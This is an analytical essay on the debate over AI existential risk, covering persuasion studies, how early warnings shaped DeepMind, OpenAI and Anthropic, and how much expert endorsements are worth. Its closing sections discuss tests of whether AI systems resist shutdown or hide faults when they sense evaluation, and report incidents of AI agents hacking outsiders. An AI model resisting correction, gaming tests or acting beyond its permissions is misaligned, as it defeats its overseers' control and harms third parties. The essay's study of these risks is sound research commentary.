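The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress. On three tests of language models, the specialists had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the scores that models went on to reach, while the superforecasters had given only 9, 7 and 20 percent. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters a little less on the speed of AI progress, but it is weak evidence about whether advanced AI will turn on people.

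### Does it matter who is speaking?

Many advocates have assumed that endorsement by respected experts would persuade other experts, but none of these experiments properly tested that assumption. Alexander removed authors' names so that people would judge the text alone. One of his four essays relied on famous names, and it kept less of its effect after a month than the others. Alexander attributed the drop to chance, though, and the essay was also much shorter.

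In a pilot survey, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and a colleague showed 28 AI researchers several introductions to AI safety, mostly written pieces, and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other AI researchers and disliked philosophical ones. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

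It is impossible to tell whether the researchers liked Steinhardt's posts for his standing, his style or his conclusions. Readers of the survey pointed out that the posts hardly mention extinction, which made them easy to agree with. One reader proposed repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, so that some researchers would see a philosopher's essay under the name of a well-known AI scientist. Gates thought status probably mattered but doubted there would be enough time, money and access to researchers for such a test.

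The 2023 debate provides indirect evidence. For both sides, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds. People who had spent weeks on the arguments still expected to learn something from their peers' conclusions. This is consistent with a cascade, but it would also be sensible if those peers had looked at evidence of their own.

### Comparing the methods

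| Method | People or fields studied | Evidence | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a field (Snodin) | Ten technology fields | Histories coded by two people | Median of 18 years | Eight became self-sustaining |
| Funding bioethics (Muehlhauser) | American medical schools | One history, no comparison group | 12 years between surveys | Required courses went from none to 84% |
| Essay (Slate Star Codex) | Blog readers | Random assignment with a placebo | One sitting | Up about 0.5 on a 10-point scale |
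| Public talk (Kestin and Soares) | Harvard audience | Before and after, no control group | About an hour | Up 6 percentage points |
| Interview (Gates) | AI researchers | Their own reports, no control group | One conversation | 51% reported a lasting effect |
| Tournament (Karger and colleagues) | Specialists and superforecasters | Before and after | Four months | No material change |
| Structured debate (Forecasting Research Institute) | Specialists and superforecasters | Before and after | Eight weeks | 0.10% to 0.12%, and 25% to 20% |

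The essay and the talk concern fairly well-informed members of the public. Only Gates's interviews and pilot survey mainly concern working AI researchers. In the debate, most of the experts were already worried, and the people they failed to persuade were mostly careful generalists. Neither the debate nor the tournament should be read as a failure to persuade experts. No controlled experiment in the table shows what would change the mind of an AI researcher who, like LeCun, knows the argument and rejects it.

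Argument works quickly on people who have not heard it before but is much less effective on people who have. This limits what more essays and talks can achieve, because fewer people are new to the subject each year. Field-building is much slower and its effect less certain, but it can produce demonstrations, which argument lacks. The successful fields Snodin and Kinniment studied had prototypes, some of Gates's researchers wanted examples from existing systems, and the sceptics in the debate wanted demonstrations. Spending money on experiments that test whether AI systems resist correction would therefore probably persuade more informed doubters than spending the same amount on publicity. Such tests could also reduce concern. The worried side in the debate said they would be less worried if METR and similar groups had found no such abilities by 2030.

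## Did the early warnings hasten the technology they warned about?

Anyone who argues that superintelligence is dangerous must first argue that people could build it and that it would be enormously powerful. A listener can accept both points and decide to build it before anyone else does, out of ambition or fear of what a rival would do with it. Szilárd's letter to Roosevelt appealed to fear of a rival by raising the prospect of a German atomic bomb.

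Several founders of today's leading AI companies reasoned in much the same way, and some of the emails showing this are now public. The warnings clearly influenced who built advanced AI, but it is harder to establish whether they also made it arrive sooner.

### DeepMind

In 2001 Yudkowsky set up a mailing list called SL4, whose advertised subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Shane Legg, who would found DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the list and was later an early user of LessWrong, the community blog Yudkowsky created around 2009. The philosopher and historian Émile Torres traces these ties in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. DeepMind's explicit goal was to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. In 2011, after about a year of running the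 company, Legg wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

DeepMind's first money also came through Yudkowsky's circle. In 2006 he, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. According to Torres, Hassabis later went to Thiel's mansion to ask for support, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, also records that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded of the danger, invested in later rounds and came to own about 1 percent of the company.

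It is less clear that the warning itself hastened the technology. When Legg joined SL4, Yudkowsky's institute still wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner, so Legg first encountered enthusiasm there. He also had an academic route to the subject and wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.

Thiel seems to have stayed excited about AI but stopped fearing it. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Keach Hagey's Altman biography *The Optimist*, describes Thiel as a mentor of both Altman and Yudkowsky. He now calls those who worry about AI "black-pilled and Luddite". In a lecture reported by Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

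### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders left a better record, because Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made many of their emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, along with others the company released.

On 25 May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit. A month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk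 agreed.

Fear of DeepMind persisted after OpenAI's launch. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, later told Musk that he too worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to The Tech Emails Files, an archive of executives' correspondence. This fear differs from the concern about losing control of AI, because a dictator's AI would do what its owner wanted, but both rest on the belief that the first AGI could decide the future.

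Altman was asking for money from a man who already feared AI, so the first email may show what he thought would persuade Musk rather than what he believed. This matters less than it seems to the question of hastening, because the warnings either influenced Altman as a founder or were something he expected to influence a donor. He also said similar things in public that year. Torres quotes a blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

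In February 2023 Altman tweeted about Yudkowsky: "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The tweet, reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), added that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Two months earlier Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met, so his influence on Altman came through his writing.

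Altman knows firsthand why he started OpenAI, but his account of DeepMind is second-hand. He also had a reason to exaggerate, since Yudkowsky was one of his harshest critics and the claim let Altman blame him for the technology he had warned about. The specific claims fit the other evidence, but "more than anyone else" is hard to believe of someone who built none of the systems.

### Anthropic, and a new lab for every disagreement

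In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first big funding round, putting in $25 million of the $124 million raised. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for much of Open Philanthropy's work, also invested. Many of the early staff came from effective altruism, the movement that had done most to spread concern about AI among young people.

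Others who worried about AI also started companies to build it. Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his AI company, xAI, four months later. Sutskever eventually left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence.

The argument for founding a careful lab can be repeated indefinitely. Someone who thinks AGI is coming and must be in trustworthy hands, and who trusts themselves more than whoever is ahead, has a reason to start a lab. The next person who distrusts that founder has the same reason. Altman and Musk did not trust Hassabis, and Musk came to distrust Altman. Even if they all acted in good faith, the result would be more labs competing, each with less time to be careful.

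Early in OpenAI's history, in January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away to everyone "may increase the risk to the world", and pointed him to an essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander worried that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing the science helps whoever cares least about safety. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that in the meantime sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

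Staying competitive also took far more money than donors would give. Musk thought that announcing $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and wanted to announce $1 billion. But as a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune (2024). By September 2016, Altman was negotiating with Microsoft to buy $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk said the proposed terms made him "feel nauseous".

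### Would it have happened anyway?

Torres makes the strongest claim, that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race to AGI. The best evidence for something like this is that AGI used to be an unfashionable goal. Altman recalled in Fortune (2025) that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that pursuing it could ruin a career. A few rich believers could make a large difference then. They gathered people in one place and paid them to work openly on something that university departments and ordinary investors would have laughed at.

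But much of the progress had nothing to do with the warnings. Hinton's group in Toronto, including Sutskever, built the deep network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012. At the time, Hinton paid little attention to any threat to humanity. Google soon hired both men. LeCun worked at Facebook and Andrew Ng at Baidu, and neither thought the concern worth much of his time. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

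The emails about pay are good evidence of commercial demand because nobody wrote them to make a historical argument. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, listed what his recruits could earn elsewhere. Facebook was paying one of them $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Companies were competing for these people almost seven years before ChatGPT, and OpenAI mostly hired them away from other employers.

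Money is also easier to replace at some times than at others. Tallinn has said in his own defence that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him ordinary venture capital would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. That is plausible for 2021 but much less so for 2010, when DeepMind had no product and an embarrassing goal. Thiel's $1.85 million may therefore have mattered more than the $124 million that went to Anthropic eleven years later. Part of its effect would have been indirect, since DeepMind's success frightened Musk and Altman into starting a competitor.

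OpenAI probably did more to speed up the public race than the underlying science. Google had PaLM, the model whose explanations of jokes shocked Hinton, months before ChatGPT appeared, but had not opened it to the public. PaLM doesn't clearly show what Google would have done without OpenAI, though, because OpenAI had released its own large language model, GPT-3, two years before PaLM. OpenAI itself nearly didn't release ChatGPT, according to a Forbes report cited by Simon Willison.

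The early warnings may have helped persuade scientists to take the concern seriously in a way that none of the people giving them wanted, by alarming founders who then built a system impressive enough to worry the experts. Without that system, Bengio might have gone on with his research for another year or two.

### How many years?

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much the warnings hastened the technology. Such an estimate would depend on how fast the field would have moved without the labs that grew out of the warnings. About seven years passed between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT's release. If the field had moved at 95 percent of its actual speed without those labs, the same progress would have taken 7 ÷ 0.95, or about 7.4 years, and ChatGPT's equivalent would have arrived four or five months later. At 75 percent, the progress would have taken about 9.3 years, a delay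 of more than two years. Both percentages are guesses, and people who know the history well could defend either.

Any speedup the warnings had produced by 2022 also might not last. Computer chips kept improving for reasons unrelated to AGI, so a field that started later would have had faster machines and could have made up part of the delay. It might even have advanced more abruptly, leaving less time to study weaker systems first. The warnings could therefore have brought ChatGPT forward by two years but superintelligence by much less.

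Some evidence would help to tell the two accounts apart.

- Google's and Facebook's internal budgets for language models would show whether spending was already rising steadily or jumped after OpenAI's releases. A jump would suggest that OpenAI hastened the work.
- Records of investors who turned DeepMind down in 2010, if there were any, would show how easily Hassabis could have replaced Thiel.
- The plans of the people OpenAI hired would show whether they would have done the same research at Google. Sutskever is the most important case.
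- A list of the main technical advances, with the employer and the motives of those who made them, would show how many depended on people the warnings had moved.

Lawsuits are a promising source of such documents, as *Musk v. Altman* has shown. Until more come out, a modest acceleration seems most likely to fit the record. The warnings clearly helped create DeepMind and OpenAI, but large companies were already paying heavily for the same skills.

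### The case for careful builders

Founders who accept the concern reply that if somebody will build AGI regardless, it is better for the people in front to worry about it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, calls a victory for "the good guys" the second-best outcome. He also finds it hard to worry much about who wins if the AI stays under control. The founders' reply therefore depends mostly on whether careful people are better at keeping AI under control, and less on whether they would rule more kindly.

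Amodei also argues that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he calls this strategy a "race to the top" and says it works far better for a company at the frontier.

Some of the record supports him. He lists costly decisions Anthropic made in the previous year. It backed SB 53, a state law on AI, when regulation was unpopular. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of one called Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, and clashed with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, agrees that these decisions cost the company a good deal, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

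Worried founders also say things that other executives probably wouldn't, and politicians who want to regulate AI can now quote them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 extinction statement. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

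### What the careful builders did

Amodei was answering the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who had his own list of criticisms of Anthropic. The company had made deals for $500 billion of computing power and was designing its own chips. It was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and by its own measure its model Claude now led 26 percent of that work. In a letter it later walked back, it had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. It had also circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and conceded that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better.

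Calvin's most important item concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the safeguards it needs before going further. Earlier versions committed the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. But the promise to stop was the clearest difference between a careful leading company and any other leading company, and Anthropic gave it up while, by its own account, its models were becoming more dangerous.

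On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its pledges, and "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

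Some of the signers had helped make the concern respectable. Nate Soares is president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Huw Price co-founded the Cambridge centre. Thomas Dietterich received one of the grants that followed Musk's 2015 gift. David Krueger had proposed the one-sentence form of the extinction statement. Torres, who blames some of the other signers for the race, also signed.

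The length of the list proves little because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the signers rarely agree on anything about AI. They include accelerationists, who want it built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the best-known accelerationist movement, is presumably not objecting that Anthropic moves too quickly. In the statement, the signers also single out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company, but they do not argue that its rivals are safer. Amodei could accept most of the facts in the statement and still maintain that the world would be worse off if someone else were in the lead.

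Nobody can observe that other world, but if his theory is right and a careful leader raises everyone's standards, competition in this one should be getting safer. Hassabis, who has led one of these labs longer than anyone, worried about the opposite in a June 2026 conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He feared a "race to the bottom" among the top labs, in what he called "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. OpenAI, founded partly to be safer than DeepMind, had meanwhile fought state proposals for mandatory audits. In an October 2022 email that Willison quotes, sent shortly before ChatGPT's release, Altman told OpenAI's board that one of its plans would help discourage rivals from releasing models as strong as its own and make it harder for newcomers to find investors. If OpenAI hoped to hold back competitors this way, it had failed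 within months.

The theory also gives its followers a reason to abandon their own safeguards. After the companies reached an agreement with the White House in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this cannot justify stopping while its rivals continue, and in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so.

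## Does acceptance by established figures show that the concern is right?

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all warned about losing control of AI while building it, so outsiders may reasonably wonder how much weight to give their warnings. Hinton and Bengio have less commercial interest in AI, but they could still be wrong. Most people can't check the technical argument themselves, so they have to rely to some extent on who believes it.

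### How much is an endorsement worth?

An endorsement is good evidence if the endorser knows something relevant, judged the matter independently, and would probably have said something different if the claim were false. People easily forget the last condition. Someone who predicts rain every day will be right whenever it rains, but their predictions don't help you work out which days will be wet.

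Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much these conditions matter. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the endorsement if it is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you give the loss-of-control concern a 1 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each endorsement is twice as likely if the concern is right as if it is wrong. Ten independent endorsements double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 99, which is a probability of about 91 percent. But if one person judged the matter and the other nine copied, the ten endorsements double the odds only once, and the probability rises to about 2 percent.

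People who examined the concern and declined to endorse it also count as evidence. Suppose 40 percent of experts who examine the concern would endorse it if it were right, and 20 percent if it were wrong. Each endorsement then doubles the odds that the concern is right, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, so 24 independent refusals almost exactly cancel ten independent endorsements.

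| Invented case | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent endorsements | 1,024 | 91% |
| Three groups of endorsers, with copying inside each group | 8 | 7% |
| Ten endorsers copying one another | 2 | 2% |
| Ten independent endorsements and 24 independent refusals | About 1 | 1% |

Hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but nobody published a count of those who considered it carefully and declined to sign.

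Endorsements can also lack independence because they rest on the same evidence, even if nobody copied anyone else. Hinton and Bengio each gave their own reasons, but both were reacting to large language models that appeared within about a year of each other. If those models are a poor guide to what comes next, both men made the same mistake. Their two endorsements are therefore stronger evidence than one, but weaker than two from people who had looked at different evidence. LeCun's refusal to endorse the concern should also be weighed against them.

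The established figures' knowledge is relevant to only part of the claim. Hinton knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, which helps him judge whether a network will pick up the wrong goal. That knowledge helps him much less in judging whether a machine could defeat governments that were trying to stop it, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) compares the AI warnings with those before the *Challenger* disaster, when the experts knew far more. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals for the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. A NASA official said he was "appalled", Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. The engineers had designed the system that failed. Price acknowledges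 that AI researchers are not as close to the machine they are warning about, because nobody has built it yet.

Price argues that their warnings deserve attention anyway, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk from AI should certainly be no higher than that.

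By this standard, endorsements hardly matter. Both 1 percent and 2 percent are far above one in 10 million, so somebody who gave the signatures no weight would still have to take the concern seriously. The obvious objection is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a terrible enough story. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities are experts' judgements, so he is relying on endorsement again. His principle is a good reason to study the concern but no reason to believe it, and Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, says he is not taking a side on whether it is true.

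### Do AI companies gain from the fear?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies have improved on the tobacco industry's methods. In December 1953 American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) says AI executives instead draw attention to future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small and their products look all-powerful. He says this also suggests that only the people who build such systems can control them.

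Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they met to plan this.

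Some of his history is wrong. He says company heads published the extinction statement, but a nonprofit organised it and they signed it. He also says that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. That may be literally true, but the White House report of that year discussed superintelligent machines, though only to set the concern aside.

The concern is also much older than the companies. Even *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical essay in Tech Policy Press, traces it to Wiener's 1960 article, published 55 years before OpenAI was founded. Wiener had no AI product to promote, and neither did Bengio, who was at a university when he changed his mind.

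Most leaders of the largest technology companies played down fear of AI, though they would have had reason to spread it if it sold AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. The fear also didn't reliably keep regulation away. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable for harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta fought it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

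Kayser-Bril's explanation fits a young company that needs money and recruits better than an established one. Altman gave his starkest warnings in 2015, when he was looking for backers. By November 2023, when he had a successful product and regulators were paying attention, he expected "the best world ever". He may have honestly changed his mind, but he could also have made both statements because they suited his company.

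If an executive would give the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning doesn't change the odds under Bayes' rule. A reader who distrusts Altman and Amodei can therefore ignore their endorsements, but has no reason to treat them as evidence that the danger isn't real. The argument from endorsements then depends on people like Hinton and Bengio.

### What if a few donors paid for the field?

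*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a student might become concerned about advanced AI. She joins a university society to discuss ethics, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads papers posted on the same forums. Career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, and the community's members move into companies, universities and policy organisations.

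A few rich people paid for much of this. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried added a large new funder, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with his exchange later that year. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community carried on without him.

Donors can distort a field by funding people who already find the danger plausible. The field will then fill with such people, though all of them may be sincere. Few fellowships fund work to show that superintelligence would be harmless. In the invented example, a hundred researchers who came through the same forums and fellowships might add no more than two or three independent judgements.

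Isolation makes this worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extreme risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and may have lost some of the strengths of academic work as well as its drawbacks. Ahmed and colleagues found that this community relies heavily on trust and reputation. In response, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their materials and the results of attempts to refute their claims, so that outsiders can challenge those claims.

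Even peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk make many bold claims with little support, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who searched two large academic databases and read the 81 articles that fitted their criteria. Some authors tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, and one expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality, though the loss-of-control argument depends on neither assumption. Bareis and colleagues worry that acclaimed scientists lend the subject considerable legitimacy that the quality of the papers doesn't justify.

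Their review is good evidence that the academic literature is uneven. It is weaker evidence about the best arguments, since much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and other writing that they left out, as they acknowledge.

Who paid for an argument doesn't determine whether it is valid. Anyone who can follow the mathematics can check Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about interruptible robots, whoever funded it. Funding matters more when readers have to take something on trust, such as a researcher's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. A sensible reader would discount such estimates heavily.

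### Does the concern distract from present harms?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that making extinction a global priority would take limited attention and money away from the problems of surveillance, disinformation, biased software and AI's effects on workers. All four are AI researchers. One is a vice president at Google, and the other three belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, so they are familiar with his case.

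They also reject the danger on its merits. Machines depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they think a superintelligence would want to keep us alive. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build, giving people many chances to intervene. This is a reasonable argument about timing, but it depends on people recognising and taking those chances. A machine that behaved well until it no longer needed us would give them little reason to intervene.

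In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

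The stories about catastrophe slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever stories they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, which raises the odds of a chance finding, this result fell just short of the usual standard of significance. It disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Their title is therefore a little too strong, but they found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms.

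Other research also suggests that the public is hard to distract in this way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

These studies measure opinion, but the critics worry mainly about laws and budgets. It is easier for a voter to care about two problems at once than for a parliament to pass laws on both. Richards and colleagues give an example of a real conflict. Restricting the public release of AI models makes sense if the fear is that a machine might escape, but it can also make it harder for outsiders to inspect the models and for small firms to compete with large ones. Yampolskiy and a co-author reply that the choice between safety and other priorities is a false one, because work on safe machines helps with both. That is true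 of some research, such as work on detecting manipulation, but not of every law. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare what governments and foundations spent on present harms before and after 2023 with what they would otherwise have spent.

The concern could be correct even if it takes money from more urgent problems. The distraction argument is about priorities and is irrelevant to whether a superintelligent machine would accept correction.

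### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich was a respected Stanford biologist who had helped found the study of how plants and butterflies evolve together. In 1968 he published *The Population Bomb*, which he and his wife, Anne, had drafted in about three weeks from his lecture notes. The book began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. It sold more than 2 million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show*, America's most popular late-night programme, more than 20 times.

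His forecasts became more specific. Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026), published shortly after his death, recalls his predictions that 65 million Americans would die of famine in the 1980s and that India could never feed 200 million more people. India's population has since grown by more than 800 million.

Famines in the 1970s killed 4 to 5 million people, mostly because of war, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. The share of people who were hungry fell from about one in four when the book appeared to about one in ten, while the world's population more than doubled. Farmers had adopted better seeds and new irrigation methods, and were using more fertiliser. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) concludes that deadly famines had become increasingly political, caused more by war and oppressive government than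 by any overall shortage of food.

Meanwhile governments and international organisations had acted on the fear. In India, many states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards or medical care. Smithsonian magazine reports that doctors sterilised more than 8 million men and women in 1975 alone, and that Robert McNamara, the head of the World Bank, welcomed India's progress. China's one-child policy led to forced abortions on an enormous scale.

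Ehrlich said he had never supported the brutality. But the *Washington Examiner*'s *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* points to a chapter in which he suggested sterilising all Indian men with three or more children, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done that without force. It is less clear how much he contributed, because the World Bank, the Population Council and others were also promoting population control, and India's government made its own decisions. *Nature*'s *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says his work encouraged the policies in both countries but also helped make contraception more widely available.

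Ehrlich later told Smithsonian magazine that the book's main effect had been to make population control a respectable topic. So he had gained acceptance for a forecast that was badly wrong.

Ehrlich's expertise was real but only partly relevant. He knew how insect populations grow, but the forecast depended on farming, economics and politics. He also did not reach the idea independently, since as a student he had read William Vogt's *Road to Survival*, a 1948 book with much the same message. Later endorsements were vaguer than the forecast. In a defence that appears on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, Ehrlich cited 58 academies of science as agreeing with him in 1994. By his own account, they agreed that population growth was a major problem, a much weaker claim than that hundreds of millions would starve by 1980. LeCun's signature on the 2015 AI letter is weak support for Bostrom for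 the same reason.

Ehrlich also bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five raw materials would rise, which tested his ideas better than any endorsement could. All five prices fell.

His failure was one of several. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, from bombers in the 1930s to the exhaustion of metals in the 1970s, and ends with AI. The essay is too dismissive of some dangers, including nuclear winter, but the record is a good reason to start by giving such predictions a low probability.

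The record can't include a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Forecasts of famine or collapse don't have that problem, and most of those failed too. The essay also accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction needs to be examined separately. Hunger fell because people changed how they farmed, and LeCun expects engineers to solve AI's problems in a similar way. But crops don't resist farmers' efforts to improve them, so the comparison assumes that AI systems won't resist correction, which is the point in dispute.

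### Evidence from the machines themselves

Bareis and colleagues write that nobody can prove or disprove forecasts of uncontrollable AI. That is true of the whole forecast until somebody builds a superintelligence, but researchers can already test parts of the argument on existing systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026 collects much of this work. Its reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as the Royal Society, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, so one circle of donors could hardly have controlled its content.

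Results such as OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof in September 2026 are strong evidence for the first part of the argument, that people can build machines more capable than themselves at difficult intellectual work. They provide almost no evidence about the other two parts, because a perfectly obedient machine could have found the same proof.

Training experiments show that machines sometimes acquire the wrong goals, as happened with the coin-collecting agent and the systems that grew more convincing but no more accurate. It is more important to know whether these faults become rarer or better hidden as systems improve. To find out, researchers have to repeat the same tests on successive generations of systems.

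Whether machines resist correction is the most disputed part. Researchers can test this by giving a system a task, telling it that someone is about to switch it off, and watching what it does. Resistance is stronger evidence if nothing in the instructions hinted at it, since language models readily play a role that a prompt suggests. Good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks if the system can tell that it is being tested. Even so, under Bayes' rule, if seeing resistance would raise your estimate of the danger, not seeing it in the same test must lower your estimate at least slightly, so an advocate can't dismiss every good result as a trick.

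Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems but are harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and Claude models also hacked outsiders. Anthropic at first told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained its cases. If careless staff had pointed an obedient program at the wrong target, the break-ins would be about as likely whether or not the concern was right. They would be much stronger evidence for the concern if the systems had understood that their developers would object and gone ahead anyway. Investigators need full records of each system's actions and instructions to determine which happened.

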